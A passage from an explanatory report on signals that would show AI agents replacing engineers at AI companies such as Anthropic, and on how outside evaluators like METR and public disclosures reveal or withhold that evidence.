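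National statistics are even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the employment study, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, where unemployment had been 4.2 percent in June. Anthropic has only about 2,000 technical staff. If ten companies each dismissed that many people at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

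Revenue per employee can mislead too. In its fifth year, Anthropic had two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta had at the same age, after adjusting for inflation. But AI companies spend heavily on chips, so high revenue per employee doesn't show that software has replaced engineers.

### What outsiders can see

The early signals are the easiest to see from outside, while the late ones depend almost entirely on what companies disclose:

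| Signal | Timing | How outsiders could learn of it | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer junior postings and hires | Early | Job advertisements and career profiles | Strong at Anthropic |
| Work redesigned for agents | Early | Company reports and interviews with staff | Under way at Anthropic |
| Research passes a speed threshold | Early | Company statements and outside evaluators | Anthropic says it has met its own, on expected progress |
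| People handle only exceptions | Late | Company records | Agents still often wait for people |
| Large projects run without engineers | Late | Company records | Only small or well-scored examples |
| Engineers no longer improve results | Late | Controlled tests inside a company | No direct evidence for research as a whole |
| Total headcount | Misleading | Company filings and career profiles | Still growing at Anthropic |
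| Amount of code | Misleading | Company reports | Rising fast |

Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but their access varies. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR's staff carried out its October assessment inside the company, with much closer access.

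Outside reviewers find mistakes more easily when they have closer access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It also recommended that Anthropic publish evidence that would change earlier than survey answers.

But giving an evaluator access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it, as Anthropic's redactions in the October assessment showed. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers could tell that important evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves.

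Securities law may give outsiders another source of information. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks to investors, and Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met its threshold. It has less reason to disclose in a prospectus that agents ran a project without engineers, unless this affects its finances.

Companies could publish some of the late signals without helping their competitors. For example, they could report how many times people step in per 100 hours of agents' work, with separate figures for small experiments and large training runs. This would reveal very little about how they train their models. If the number fell close to zero for large runs, it would give outsiders much better evidence that the role was ending than job advertisements do.
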